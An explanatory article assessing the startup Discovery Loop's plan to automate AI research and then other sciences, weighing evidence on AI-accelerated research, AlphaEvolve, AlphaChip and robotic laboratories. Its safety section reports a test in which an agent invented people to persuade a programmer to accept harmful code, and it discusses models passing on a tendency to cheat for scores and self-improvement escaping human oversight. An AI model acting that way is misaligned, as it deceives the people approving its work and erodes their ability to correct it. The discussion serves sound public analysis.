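The total of 5,000 loops doesn't show how many improved anything or by how much, and those are the facts that matter most. If 1% of the loops succeeded and each success made training 1% faster, the 50 improvements would make training 64% faster if they all combined, which would be an excellent result for four months' work. But if all 5,000 loops had tested useless changes, flukes alone could have given the company a couple of hundred apparent successes and no progress. Given who is choosing the targets, the truth is surely nearer to the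 first case.

### Ten times as productive as whom?

Dean's boldest claim in December is that, by "various metrics", his 43 staff are "at least 10x as productive per person" as the people the team has seen elsewhere. He does not say what the metrics are, who those other people are, or what period the comparison covers.

Some metrics would make the claim of tenfold productivity almost trivial to meet. Anyone who lets agents write freely can multiply their lines of code, though much of the extra code may be worthless. The number of experiments per person depends heavily on how many chips each person can use. The tenfold figure may also be a restatement of the claim about scale, since a team of 43 that runs as many experiments as an organisation of 430 runs ten times as many per person.

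Even with a good metric, the comparison would mix several causes. Discovery Loop selected its staff from thousands of applicants. They are writing new software with no customers or old products to support, which is faster than changing a system that millions of people depend on. They also have few colleagues to consult. A similar team might have outpaced a department at a large company before agents existed, so the tenfold figure does not measure what the agents or the four tools contributed. If the founders are comparing their present work with what they saw at Google a few years ago, part of the difference comes from better AI models that everyone can now use.

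People are also poor judges of how much AI helps them. In 2025 the research group METR published *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*, which reports a trial in which 16 programmers did 246 tasks on software they knew well, with AI randomly allowed or forbidden for each task. They took 19% longer with AI, but afterwards believed it had made them 20% faster. Agents have improved so much since then that the slowdown is little guide to a company in late 2026. The programmers' mistaken belief is still a good reason to ask what Dean's metrics are, because some measures of productivity are little more than impressions.

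Even so, a very able team with plenty of compute, agents that work overnight and no bureaucracy could well do some kinds of work ten times as fast as a typical group in a big company. The same speedup is much less likely to apply to everything the staff do, including hiring, deciding what to build and working out why a result is wrong.

### What would make the claims checkable

Some people outside the company may already be able to judge its work. Dean writes that a few other companies have begun to see early results and are excited about the work, but he doesn't name the companies or say what the results are. Their excitement is weak evidence, since a company can be excited by a demonstration without trying the system on its own problems or paying for it. If one of them announced that Discovery Loop's agents had made its chips faster or its models cheaper to train, and explained how it had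 measured the gain, that would be stronger evidence than any count of loops.

Discovery Loop could make its figures more informative without revealing much. It could define a loop and state how many it had started, finished and abandoned. For each successful loop, it could give the score before and after, the compute used, the hours people spent, and whether the gain held up in a repeat run on data the agents had not seen. Readers need the number of abandoned loops to calculate the success rate and to put the successes in context, since a company that runs thousands of attempts will always have a few impressive ones to show.

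Testing the productivity claim requires a comparison in which as little as possible differs except the tools. The company could randomly assign similar tasks to be done by its staff with either the full system or an ordinary harness and Git. It would have to measure the time until the work was finished and correct, including repairs, since agents can produce a first draft quickly and leave mistakes for someone else to find. The result would apply only to Discovery Loop's own staff and tasks, but it would separate the effect of the software from the effect of hiring exceptional people.

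A public contest would be an even simpler way for outsiders to check an improvement without seeing the company's private code. In the NanoGPT speedrun, for instance, competitors try to train a small language model to a fixed score in the shortest time on eight Nvidia H100 chips. Anyone with the same chips can rerun a winning entry. The task is tiny compared with training a frontier model, and an improvement there might not carry over to larger models, but it is the kind of problem with a measurable outcome that Discovery Loop says its system can solve.

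## Why it starts with machine learning research

Contests like the NanoGPT speedrun are possible because a machine learning experiment happens entirely inside a computer. An agent can write the experiment as a program, run it and read the result as a number. An agent doing chemistry would need a person or a robot to mix the reagents. Machine learning therefore meets the company's condition of a measurable outcome more easily than almost any other science.

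The founders have left most of this argument implicit, but they have explained why they want to be their own first customers. Discovery Loop said on its August website that it would use its automated research to "rapidly optimize our own technology stack" before moving to other fields, and in the launch thread that Jacobs reprinted, Dean called the rapid feedback from this approach "the way to build something amazing". This is sensible, because a company that sold its system to a drug maker might wait years to learn whether the agents had chosen good molecules. If the agents make Discovery Loop's own training runs faster, its engineers will notice within a day, and if the agents break something, the engineers can ask each other what happened.

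Improvements in machine learning can also make later ones easier to find. If agents find a way to train models with 10% less compute, the same compute that ran 1,000 experiments can run 1,111. A better solar cell, by contrast, doesn't make the next one easier to find. This is probably the best reason to start with machine learning, and it is also the one that worries people concerned about safety.

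The claim of quick feedback holds for small models but not for the largest. In *gw's Shortform* (2026), gw, a pseudonymous contributor to the forum LessWrong, reports outside estimates that the largest training runs take three to four months. A loop could test hundreds of ideas on small models in that time, but it could test whether they work together at full scale only three or four times a year.

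The choice also puts the company in competition with OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, which already use their own models to speed up their research and have far more compute. By contrast, few organisations with comparable resources are using AI to search for cheaper ways to purify water.

### How AI could improve AI

Recursive self-improvement is the use of AI to improve AI, with each improved version helping to make the next. In *Updates from METR report*, published by the research organisation Forethought, Davidson (2026) splits the process into three stages. First, a more capable model does more research labour. Second, the extra labour increases total research effort, which also depends on the compute available for experiments. Third, the greater effort produces a more capable model, and the cycle repeats.

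At Discovery Loop, agents running on the current model might discover a training method that needs 10% less compute. The team would use it to train the next model on the same budget, and that model might be slightly better at designing experiments. Agents running on the new model could then find the next improvement sooner, or find one that the old model would have missed. Human researchers have always built better tools for themselves, but those tools did not make the next generation of researchers any cleverer.

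Such a loop can speed up or slow down. Suppose each new gain takes 1.5 times as much research as the one before, because people and agents find the easy ideas first. If each gain doubles the speed of research, the next one takes three quarters as long, and progress accelerates. If each gain makes research only 1.2 times as fast, the next one takes 25% longer, and progress slows down even though every model is better than the last.

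The most extreme forecasts come from assuming that nothing stops the acceleration. If the first generation takes 12 months and each later one takes half as long as the one before, the times are 12, 6, 3 and 1.5 months, and so on. They never add up to more than 24 months, so in theory an infinite number of generations would fit into two years.

Dean's objection to unlimited acceleration applies here, since training, computing and evaluation still take time. If 4 of the original 12 months go on training and testing that agents cannot shorten, the generations take 12, 8, 6 and 5 months, and get ever closer to 4 without going below it. Dean is surely right that this rules out infinite speed, but the laboratory would still end up producing almost three generations a year instead of one.

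The four months might also shrink if agents find ways to reach the same result with a shorter run, although AI laboratories have generally used such savings to train more capable models instead of finishing early. How far the loop can go therefore depends on how much of the work has to wait for compute. Two sets of measurements published in November 2026 are relevant to this.

### Signs that progress is speeding up

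On November 22, OpenAI's chief scientist published *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026), which reports how well each of the company's base models predicts text it has not seen. AI companies usually keep these results secret. Pachocki wanted developers to use the measure as a basis for shared safety standards, and he thought this was urgent enough to justify showing competitors where OpenAI stood.

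The measure is log-perplexity, also called pretraining loss. Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, explains it with the sentence "I really like chocolate". The model is given the first three words and assigns a probability to every possible next token. A token is a word or part of a word. The tester takes the negative natural logarithm of the probability the model gave "chocolate", repeats this for every other token in the test text, and averages the results. A lower number means better predictions.

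According to overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026), GPT-3.5 scored about 0.99 on OpenAI's test and GPT-4 about 0.91, while a model at about 0.76 began to produce groundbreaking results in mathematics. These scores mean that the models typically gave the correct next token a probability of 37%, 40% and 47% respectively. Pachocki expects further transformative abilities at scores between 0.68 and 0.70, or a typical probability of about 50%. His prediction is an extrapolation from a few cases, because nobody has a theory of why particular abilities should appear at particular scores.

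Two days later, Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026) analysed the record for METR in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*. The record covered 13 models' scores on text from OpenAI's own code. They fitted two straight lines to the scores and found that loss had fallen by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that, seven times as fast. At the new rate, a laboratory would get from 0.76 to 0.69 in a little over five months, instead of the more than three years it would need at the old rate. The acceleration is surprising because each further reduction in loss normally requires a larger multiple of compute.

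Pachocki also wrote that a rapid series of advances in pretraining, like the recent one in mathematics, could conceivably come as soon as 2027. Pretraining is the kind of problem Discovery Loop wants its agents to solve, since results can be scored automatically and small improvements add up. If he is right, the company has chosen a field where its method will soon work very well, but OpenAI may make the advances first.

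However, gw attributes the jump to OpenAI catching up. gw argues that OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for two years, fixed the problem around March 2026, and then applied two years of ordinary human research all at once. If so, the curve should flatten again. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, lends this some support by pointing out that the scores barely changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years apart.

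Mowshowitz also suggests that OpenAI may not have corrected for a change in how it splits text into tokens, introduced with GPT-4o. The newer method generally uses longer tokens, which are harder to predict. Without a correction, the change would have hidden some of the progress made before 2026, making the old rate look too slow and the sevenfold ratio too large. It would not explain why loss has fallen so quickly since February.

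Loss also misses much of what makes a model useful. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) compares OpenAI's GPT-4o and o3, which had roughly the same pretraining loss but scored 127 and 149 on an index of capabilities. Most of the difference came from reinforcement learning after pretraining. Broader indexes of this kind have stayed on trend, unlike the loss record. According to Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026), METR's researchers hypothesize, to explain this gap, that models differ in how much they benefit from writing longer answers.

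The loss record alone is not enough to establish whether AI caused the acceleration. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) provides better evidence. METR's team spent 11 weeks examining Anthropic's data on models, compute and staffing, and interviewed about 15 employees. They estimated that Anthropic was improving its models at about twice its earlier pace, and tentatively attributed 80% of the acceleration to help from AI, as Lorica (2026) summarises in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*. The estimate of the pace ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on the analysis, and fell to 1.4 when the team included models from other laboratories. Anthropic also redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, so outsiders can't fully check the reasoning.

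The pseudonymous blogger nostalgebraist offers a sceptical reading in *nostalgebraist's Shortform* (a running page begun in 2024). OpenAI's progress roughly doubled in speed in 2024, when it introduced models trained to reason at length, and nobody credited AI agents with that. Anthropic's progress doubled in speed in late 2025, which may have been the same one-off gain a year later. METR's team partly agrees, since it thinks factors other than AI mattered more in late 2025 than they do now. But METR also estimates that AI causes most of the current speedup, and that estimate deserves more weight because it rests on internal data that nostalgebraist has not seen.

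Anthropic's progress sped up although growth in its training compute did not, which Davidson takes as evidence against the view that extra research labour is nearly useless without extra compute. The evidence so far is compatible with a milder view, close to Dean's, that compute eventually caps progress at several times today's pace. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, considers a much faster outcome, superintelligence within a year, which follows from naively extrapolating compounding acceleration. That extrapolation assumes the doubling is the start of a continuing trend, for which one doubling is very little evidence.

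### How well AI does the work

The best precedent for Discovery Loop's plan to improve its own systems is *AlphaEvolve* (Novikov et al., 2025), a system from Google DeepMind, the founders' former employer. A person gives the system a working program, marks the parts it may change, and supplies a second program that scores any new version. Gemini models propose edits, and the system runs and scores each edited program and keeps the good ones as examples for later proposals.

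Google tried this on its own computing stack. AlphaEvolve wrote a new rule for assigning jobs to machines in data centres, which recovered idle capacity equal to an average of 0.7% of Google's worldwide computing resources. It also made a matrix multiplication routine used to train Gemini 23% faster. That routine was a small part of the work, so the whole training run became about 1% shorter. AlphaEvolve made another routine, for the attention step in Transformer models, 32% faster, and found a way to simplify a circuit in one of Google's future AI chips.

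The shorter training run was a real case of recursive self-improvement, since Gemini models had helped speed up Gemini's own training. But the improvement was very slow. A laboratory would need 69 successive savings of 1% to halve its training time, and Novikov and colleagues described the gains as moderate and said they took months to feed into a better version of AlphaEvolve.

These results suggest that Discovery Loop's agents can improve its scheduler and training code, probably by a few percent at a time at first. But the value of such a gain depends on the size of the customer. At Google, 0.7% of all computing resources is a great many machines. Discovery Loop, with 43 employees and rented computers, would save much less from the same discovery, so being its own first customer is more useful as a test than as a source of savings.

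People outside Google's infrastructure teams have since used AlphaEvolve. In *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale* (2025), Georgiev and colleagues, including the mathematician Terence Tao, tried it on 67 mathematical problems. It matched the best known answer in most cases and improved on it in several. In December 2025 Google began offering AlphaEvolve to selected customers of its cloud service, so some of Discovery Loop's potential customers can already get this kind of system from Google, one of Discovery Loop's investors.

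AlphaEvolve makes up for weak ideas by trying a great many of them. *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) tested something closer to a researcher's judgement. It gave Claude Opus 5.5, a model from Anthropic, eight open-ended AI research tasks. The model designed the experiments, a fixed coding agent ran them, and the model drew the conclusions, so programming skill did not affect the comparison with human experts. Compared with the best attempt at each task by any of 24 recruited experts, Opus 5.5 used experimental compute 2.3 times as efficiently, meaning it could get equally far with about 43% of the compute.

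This is the strongest answer so far to Vinyals's remark that models are poor at coming up with new ideas to try. Jaffe and Sherburn also found that the models' efficiency had doubled about every three months since December 2025. If that trend was steady, the best models caught up with the best experts only around June 2026, shortly before the founders made their slides. A plan that depended on models choosing good experiments would have been much harder to defend a year earlier.

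The result helps the company's competitors just as much. Anyone can pay to use a model like Opus 5.5, so Discovery Loop's advantage would have to come from its infrastructure, its staff or whatever it adds to the models. Dean thinks the scarce skill will be knowing which problems to work on, but *TasteVal* did not test that because its tasks came with a question already set.

Epoch AI's results in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (2026) are less encouraging. The research group gave six recent models tasks from its own work and had people grade the output against the standard it expects of employees. No model met that standard on any task. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 averaged 82% and OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra 65%, although the two score about the same on Epoch's benchmark index. Two Claude models did reach a contractor's level at analysing a data centre.

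The kinds of failure matter more here than the averages. On research tasks, the models reused existing ideas, relied on their first attempts and struggled to pick out the most important findings. An automated loop can correct the reliance on first attempts by making the agent try again until the score stops improving, but it would do less about the other two problems. The models also preferred their own output to better work by people, so it is risky to let one agent judge another's results where no automatic score exists.

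The results of the two tests are compatible because Jaffe and Sherburn measured progress per unit of compute, whereas Epoch's graders judged whether a piece of work was good enough to use. Models do better when their work gets a numerical score. This supports starting with machine learning, where such scores are plentiful. It also suggests that people will need to judge which results matter for longer than they will need to design experiments.

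### Other ventures with the same idea

Discovery Loop is one of several companies trying to automate AI research. In the week of its launch, Axios' *AI's architects say the next era of human history is here* grouped it with Recursive Superintelligence, a startup led by Richard Socher that is pursuing self-improving AI. The article also reported that Lilian Weng had left Thinking Machines Lab, which she co-founded, to lead work on recursive self-improvement at OpenAI, and that Anthropic believes Claude could soon automate nearly all AI research and engineering. For Discovery Loop, self-improvement is a step toward automating research in other sciences, while the large laboratories have a more immediate use for it because they sell the models it improves.

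Autoscience finds customers in almost the opposite way. According to SiliconANGLE's *Autoscience builds automated research lab for machine learning models with $14M* (2026), it offers large companies a managed service in which AI "scientists" and "engineers" invent, test and deploy specialised models, for example to detect fraud. Its chief executive, Eliot Cowan, wants to "compress a decade of machine learning research into months". If that meant six months, the research would go 20 times as fast as people do it now, which is ten times the speedup that METR estimated at Anthropic.

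Autoscience has one public result, a paper written by its agent, Carl, that passed peer review for a workshop at the International Conference on Learning Representations in 2025. People edited only the paper's citations and formatting. The Japanese company Sakana AI also had an AI-written paper pass review at a workshop of the same conference. Workshops accept more preliminary work than the main conference, so these papers show that an agent can complete a whole research project, but not that the research was important.

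One clear advantage of selling to outside customers first is that they stop paying for products that don't work, as a bank would with a fraud model that doesn't catch fraud. Discovery Loop plans to be its own customer, so it could be satisfied with improvements nobody else would buy. In exchange, it gets faster feedback and the freedom to let its agents break things.

### The safety objection

The people most worried about recursive self-improvement fear that AI could improve faster than people learn to understand and control it. They think this could be dangerous even if the improvement isn't infinitely fast. If a model has a hidden fault, such as a tendency to cheat for higher scores, it may pass the fault on when it helps to train its successor. People could catch this by checking the work carefully, but the loop saves time partly by having them check less of it.

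Anthropic may be further along in automating AI research than any other company, yet its chief science officer, Kaplan (2026), writes in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that "we must avoid recursive self-improvement without human oversight" because it is uncertain whether models share human aims. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, thinks that if self-improvement happens as quickly as a simple extrapolation suggests, it would probably kill everyone, though he allows that the estimates may be wrong or the laboratories could stop.

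Some of the worry comes from behaviour testers have already seen. Axios reports that the UK's AI Security Institute described a test in which an Anthropic agent invented people and tried to persuade a real programmer to accept harmful code. The test was unusually permissive and caused no known harm. It still matters to a company whose agents write code, because it suggests that an agent may treat the person who approves changes as an obstacle.

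In September 2026, Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, which would outlaw superintelligent AI and pause advanced AI development. It has not become law. In November, Casar called a narrower ban, on recursive self-improvement alone, a priority for the next Congress, according to Reason's *Bernie Sanders' 'Superintelligence' Ban Would Criminalize Today's AI...* (2026). Depending on its wording, the narrower ban could restrict Discovery Loop more than most AI companies, because its first goal is to use agents to improve its own models.

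The hardest part of such a law would be defining what it covers. AlphaEvolve shortened Gemini's training by 1%, and few people would want to make that a crime. A programmer who asks Claude to fix a bug in a training script is also using AI to improve AI. Lawmakers could instead set a threshold, such as by restricting systems that train their own successors without a person approving each one. Discovery Loop might be able to work within that rule, though waiting for approval would take away some of the speed it wants.

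AI companies have proposed limits of their own. Pachocki suggests that laboratories adopt common limits, based on pretraining loss and other measurements, and that each laboratory not cross one until it can understand and monitor its models well enough. Kaplan welcomes shared measures but sees drawbacks in relying on loss. According to Lorica, one drawback Anthropic raises is that laboratories held at a limit could use the time to look for better ways to train models. Discovery Loop's business is finding such methods, so a limit on loss could leave its most consequential work unrestricted, or even increase demand for it.

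Dean's most relevant public reply is that he doubts acceleration would be unlimited, but this answers only the most extreme version of the objection. A laboratory that went from one generation of models a year to nearly three would have about a third of the time to test each one before the next arrived. It would need much faster ways to test them, even if its progress eventually hit a limit.

A better defence of Discovery Loop is that it is small and people still direct the work. Axios noted in August that humans across the industry were choosing research goals, validating results and overseeing the computing infrastructure. A runaway process also seems less likely to start at a company with 43 employees than at a laboratory with thousands of staff and far more compute. This is only partly reassuring, because a better training method can spread. Discovery Loop is already sharing early results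 with other companies, and Google, an investor and a partner in its research framework, could use such a method on a much larger scale.

According to Cotra, Anthropic's safety policy defines when this kind of acceleration should concern the company. The threshold is met when overall progress becomes twice as fast as the best sustained rate before AI contributed much, and AI is plausibly the cause. Anthropic has told investors that it "may imminently meet" this threshold, and Cotra thinks METR's report shows that it already has. Outsiders can hold the company to the threshold, though it doesn't make a model safe.

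Neither Discovery Loop's August website nor Dean's December post contains a safety policy. By December the site's menu still had no safety page, and the only policies in the footer covered privacy and terms of use. The company is a public benefit corporation, and its website states the goal of building AI that acts as a "deeply positive, empowering force for humanity". Neither the goal nor the legal form specifies which changes an agent may make without permission, who can stop a run, or what result would make the company slow down. The company may have internal rules on this. Few companies publish a full safety policy in their first four months, but most companies that young do not have agents changing the models and infrastructure that the agents run on.

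## The scientific and engineering fields it wants to reach

After machine learning, Discovery Loop wants to take on the NAE Grand Challenges, fourteen problems that the US National Academy of Engineering chose in 2008. On its August website, it names six as examples: better medicines, health informatics (using medical data to improve care), economical solar power, clean water, computer security, and better tools for science itself. In the launch thread that Jacobs reprinted, Dean claimed only that the approach could help with subproblems of nearly all fourteen.

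Dean had used the same list at Google, where his slides *AI and Science at Google* (Dean, 2024) listed all fourteen as scientific grand challenges. The website leaves out eight of them: fusion energy, carbon sequestration, the nitrogen cycle, urban infrastructure, reverse-engineering the brain, preventing nuclear terrorism, virtual reality and personalised learning. Dean has not said which of the fourteen might be beyond the system. Preventing nuclear terrorism seems the most likely, because success would mean that an attack does not happen, though agents could still help design a better radiation detector.

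刘佳 reports that Discovery Loop will extend its methods to chip design, biology, drug discovery and materials design. A page titled *Discovery Loop* on the website of the investor Radical Ventures describes a later move into the "physical world", with targets in engineering, medicine, materials design and clean energy.

The founders have said that machine learning comes first, but they have given no timetable for any field and no order for the rest. Chip design would be a natural second step, since they have worked on it before and faster chips would help their own experiments. Dean wrote in December that agents were already working on "subproblems for future directions", so the company may have started on another field, but he didn't name one.

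### How much of the work a computer can do

Dean has said that the scientific process can be fully computerised, according to 鲍. Most of it probably can, since an agent can propose an experiment and analyse the results in any field where it can get the data. Running the experiment is the exception. A program can test another program, but it can only simulate a solar cell, and finding out whether a drug helps patients requires giving it to them.

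Computer security is the easiest of the six named challenges to automate. Suppose agents are trying to fix a flaw that lets an attacker read other users' files. The score is whether the known attack now fails while the program still passes its ordinary tests. If each attempt takes 15 minutes to test, a hundred machines can test 9,600 attempts a day. Testing is the slowest step in the loop, but it may take months for all users to install a good fix. A good score shows that the fix stops one attack, but nobody has a test that shows a large program is secure against all attacks.

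In solar energy, a computer can do much of the early search by simulation. An agent looking for a new light-absorbing material might start with its band gap, the energy light needs to free an electron inside it. A gap of about 1.3 electronvolts is close to ideal for a simple cell, so the score could combine how close a material's gap is to that figure with a prediction of whether the material is stable. A standard quantum calculation might take a few hours per material, and a computing cluster could run a thousand at once.

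The simulations are sometimes wrong. One popular version of the calculation gives silicon a band gap of about 0.6 electronvolts, when the real figure is 1.1. A loop that relied on that figure would reject silicon, the material used in nearly all solar panels. More accurate calculations take longer and still don't show whether a factory can make the material cheaply or whether it will last.

Durability is the slowest property to test. Many perovskites, a promising family of solar materials, convert light efficiently but break down in heat and moisture. A standard ageing test keeps a panel at 85°C and 85% humidity for 1,000 hours, or about six weeks. If every round of the loop had to wait for that test, the agents could complete at most eight rounds a year. They would do better to run most rounds in simulation, age only the best few materials, and use the results to correct the simulation.

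Drug discovery depends much more on physical tests. Agents looking for a compound that kills a type of cancer cell could usefully score each candidate by the share of cancer cells it kills minus the share of healthy cells it kills. Each test might take three days because the cells need time to respond, but robots can run huge numbers of tests at once. According to Scientific American's *The lab never sleeps. Can the science keep up?*, the drug company Recursion can run up to 2.2 million experiments a week, using plates with 1,536 tiny wells each and an AI system that analyses the images.

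Clinical trials are the slowest step in drug development, and neither robots nor agents can do much to shorten them. If a drug takes twelve years to develop, including four years of discovery and laboratory testing, infinitely fast agents would still leave eight years of trials and review. Roche said in March 2026 that AI had helped it develop a cancer drug candidate 25% faster than usual. Cutting the four years of early work by 25% would save one year of the twelve.

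Agents could do more good by choosing better drugs. About 90% of drugs that enter clinical trials fail. If better predictions raised the success rate from 10% to 20%, a company would need to test five drugs in trials for each approval instead of ten. That would save more money, and probably more time, than any speedup in the laboratory. In Scientific American, Brad Ringeisen, who runs the Innovative Genomics Institute in Berkeley, describes a similar choice between automating experiments to run many more of them at the same failure rate and building a more accurate model of the disease. His institute has chosen to build the model. An automated loop is better suited to running more experiments, unless they are designed to improve the model.

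Water research also faces slow tests, along with a physical limit. Agents could score a new desalination membrane by how much salt it blocks and how much energy it needs, both of which a laboratory can measure within a day. Finding out how quickly microbes clog it takes months in real seawater. Even a perfect membrane would save only about half the energy that the best plants use for separation. They use about twice the physical minimum, which is about 1 kilowatt-hour per cubic metre when half the seawater becomes fresh water. Many of the people without clean water live far from the sea and need wells, pipes and maintenance more than a better membrane.

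Health informatics also needs patients, even though much of the work is done on computers. An agent could build a program that predicts which hospital patients will develop sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection, and test it on old records in minutes. But whether the program saves lives depends on how doctors respond to its warnings, so the hospital would have to try it on new patients to find out.

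These differences make the pace Dean imagines more plausible in some fields than in others. DeepTech深科技 reports that in his August talk at Stanford he imagined cutting an experimental cycle from a week to an hour, which would make it 168 times as fast, while running thousands of experiments in parallel. That speedup is plausible for software, and for materials if the tests are simulations. But if the cells in a drug experiment need three days of that week to respond, the cycle could be at most about 2.3 times as fast.

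### AlphaChip and the argument over its results

Dean and Le helped apply machine learning to an engineering problem outside AI research with AlphaChip, a Google system for arranging the parts of a computer chip. Discovery Loop lists AlphaChip on its website among the founders' achievements. It is the closest precedent for what the company wants to do next, and engineers have argued about it for years.

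A section of a modern chip may contain hundreds of large components called macros, mostly blocks of memory, and millions of much smaller components. Engineers want to place them so that the wires are short and don't crowd together. They can't try every arrangement, because even a thousand objects can go into a thousand positions in more than 10^2,500 ways.

Mirhoseini, Goldie and colleagues (2021), including Le and Dean, described their approach in *A graph placement methodology for fast chip design*, published in Nature. An agent places the macros on a grid one at a time, guided by a neural network that takes in which components connect to which. When the last macro is down, a simpler program places the small components, and the system calculates a reward:

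reward = −(wire length + λ × congestion + γ × density)

Congestion measures how crowded the wiring is and density measures how tightly the components are packed, while λ and γ set the weight given to each. Reinforcement learning uses this reward to train the network. The agent can also train on earlier chips and apply what it learns to a new one.

Engineers ultimately care about a chip's speed, power use and area, but industrial design software can take many hours to estimate these for a single layout, so the reward is a quick approximation. The paper reported that the system took under six hours to produce layouts that matched or beat those of human experts on these measures, while the experts could take months. Google used the layouts in the next generation of its TPUs, the chips on which it trains and runs AI models.

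Critics doubted that the learning agent was responsible for the success. A Google team led by Satrajit Chatterjee argued in a paper that simpler methods could do as well or better. Google said the paper did not meet its standards for publication, and dismissed Chatterjee in March 2022. He sued for wrongful dismissal.

Cheng, Kahng and colleagues (2023), at the University of California, San Diego, independently tested the method in *Assessment of Reinforcement Learning for Macro Placement*. They used Google's released code, rebuilt the missing parts, and compared the results with other methods on publicly available chip designs. Simulated annealing generally did better. This 1980s technique makes random changes and keeps the good ones, along with a few bad ones early on so that it doesn't get stuck. The team also found that Google's code used starting positions from a commercial design tool,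 which the Nature paper had not made clear. In 2023, Andrew Kahng withdrew the favourable commentary he had written to accompany that paper. Igor Markov, a chip design researcher at the software company Synopsys, later published a broader critique.

Dean and the paper's two lead authors answered the critics in *That Chip Has Sailed* (Goldie, Mirhoseini and Dean, 2024). They objected that the San Diego team had not let the agent practise on earlier chips, had given it far less computing power than the original, and had stopped its training too soon. They also considered the test chips too old to be representative, and denied that the starting positions gave the agent an important advantage. As evidence that the method worked, they cited Google's use of it in several generations of TPUs. Google reported that AlphaChip had laid out 25 sections of Trillium, the sixth generation, with wires 6.2%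 shorter than in human experts' layouts.

The objection about practice is a good one, because learning from earlier chips was supposed to be the method's main advantage. But Google has not released the TPU designs behind its original result, so outsiders cannot repeat the comparison. Nature's editors attached a warning to the paper in 2023, then removed it in 2024 and published an addendum from the authors with more detail on the method. The critics' results on public designs also still stand.

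AlphaChip can almost certainly produce usable layouts, since Google would not risk an expensive chip on bad ones. It is much less clear that simulated annealing would have done worse with the same computing power. Architecture search had a similar problem when random search proved competitive with the leading methods. If Discovery Loop announces that its agents have beaten human engineers in some field, the most useful question will be whether a cheaper automatic method could have done the same.

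The project also shows that speeding up one step can do little to shorten a slow process. If a chip takes two years to design and AlphaChip saves two months, the design is finished about 8% sooner, and the factory then needs several more months to make the chip. Discovery Loop would also compete with Ricursive Intelligence, which AlphaChip's lead authors, Azalia Mirhoseini and Anna Goldie, have since founded to automate chip design with AI.

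### What happens when robots run the experiments

Some laboratories have already connected AI agents to robots that handle real materials. The A-Lab in Berkeley, run by the University of California and Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory, makes and tests battery materials. Its robots mix powders, bake them, and scan the products with X-rays. An AI agent then interprets the results and chooses the next recipe.

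Scientific American reports that the A-Lab works at about 100 times the speed of a human researcher. Most of that must come from working around the clock on many samples, because automation doesn't shorten the time a powder needs in the furnace, which can be three hours. Discovery Loop's agents can restart a crashed program, but work in a physical lab stops when a rack jams, a sample spills or an ingredient runs out. The A-Lab's robots can't always recover by themselves, so the system alerts a sleeping graduate student, who logs in and tries to fix the problem through the cameras.

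The A-Lab's most serious error was misinterpreting its results. In a 2023 Nature paper, its team reported that it had made 41 new materials in 17 days. Outside chemists who examined the data concluded in *Challenges in High-Throughput Inorganic Materials Prediction and Autonomous Synthesis* (Leeman et al., 2024) that the laboratory had not discovered any new materials. Many of the 41 were probably known compounds whose atoms were arranged less regularly than the software assumed. The regular and less regular arrangements can give very similar X-ray patterns. The journal later published a correction.

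If the software mistakes a known compound for a new one, the agent will treat the recipe as a success and try more like it. This error is worse than a failed experiment because the loop learns from its own results. A timer measures a program's running time directly, barring tampering, but an X-ray pattern needs interpretation, and a fast laboratory can repeat the same misinterpretation many times before anyone checks.

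A more recent test had a clearer measure of success. Early in 2026, OpenAI and the biotechnology company Ginkgo Bioworks connected an OpenAI agent to Ginkgo's robotic laboratory and asked it to make proteins more cheaply. The method mixes the molecular machinery of cells with chemicals in a small well, without any living cells. The agent chose the mixtures, the robots made them and measured the protein, and the agent used the results to plan the next round. Over several rounds and more than 36,000 different reactions, the agent cut the cost of making the protein to 40% below a published benchmark.

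That is a useful result, and a better guide than the A-Lab to what Discovery Loop's approach could do in biology. The test protein glows, so the robots could measure it easily and reliably. The cost was already a number, and small improvements in the recipe were worth having. Many biological questions have none of these advantages. The 36,000 tests also took a roomful of equipment, whereas AutoML-Zero scored that many tiny programs in seconds. Agents that run experiments in a laboratory therefore have to choose them much more carefully than agents that run them on a computer.

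Jason Kelly, who runs Ginkgo, thought the models had proved to be competent experimenters, though he sells automated laboratories and has an interest in saying so. He compares these laboratories today to Waymo's self-driving cars five years ago, which suggests he expects them to work well soon but doesn't think they do yet.

They are also expensive. A Ginkgo system at Pacific Northwest National Laboratory cost $47 million. Ringeisen's institute runs a cheaper one for about $1 million, with one automation engineer and one microbiologist, to study the microbes in cows' stomachs that lead to methane emissions. Discovery Loop could afford either, but a laboratory designed for one kind of experiment is little use for another, while the same rented computer can train a language model and simulate a solar cell.

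### Whether solving subproblems is enough

Sceptics of AI's promise for science often point out that research is slowed by things other than a lack of ideas. DeepTech深科技 contrasts Dean's plan with a July 2026 argument by Google DeepMind researchers that AI is making hypotheses easier to produce, but testing them still takes slow and expensive experiments, because cells need time to grow and chemicals need time to react. On this view, laboratory work still limits the pace of research in many fields. Regulators and customers then add further delays.

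The company has not directly answered this criticism. Dean's statement about "important subproblems" is the closest thing to a reply, though he didn't present it as one. The statement is reasonable, since agents could help with medicines without running a clinical trial. They could predict which molecules are poisonous, or design a cheaper way to manufacture a drug that doctors already use.

AlphaFold is the best evidence for this view. The DeepMind system, which the founders also list among their achievements, predicts a protein's shape from its amino acid sequence. Working out one shape in the laboratory could take months or years, and AlphaFold has predicted more than 200 million. Biologists use these predictions constantly, even though AlphaFold hasn't shortened any clinical trials.

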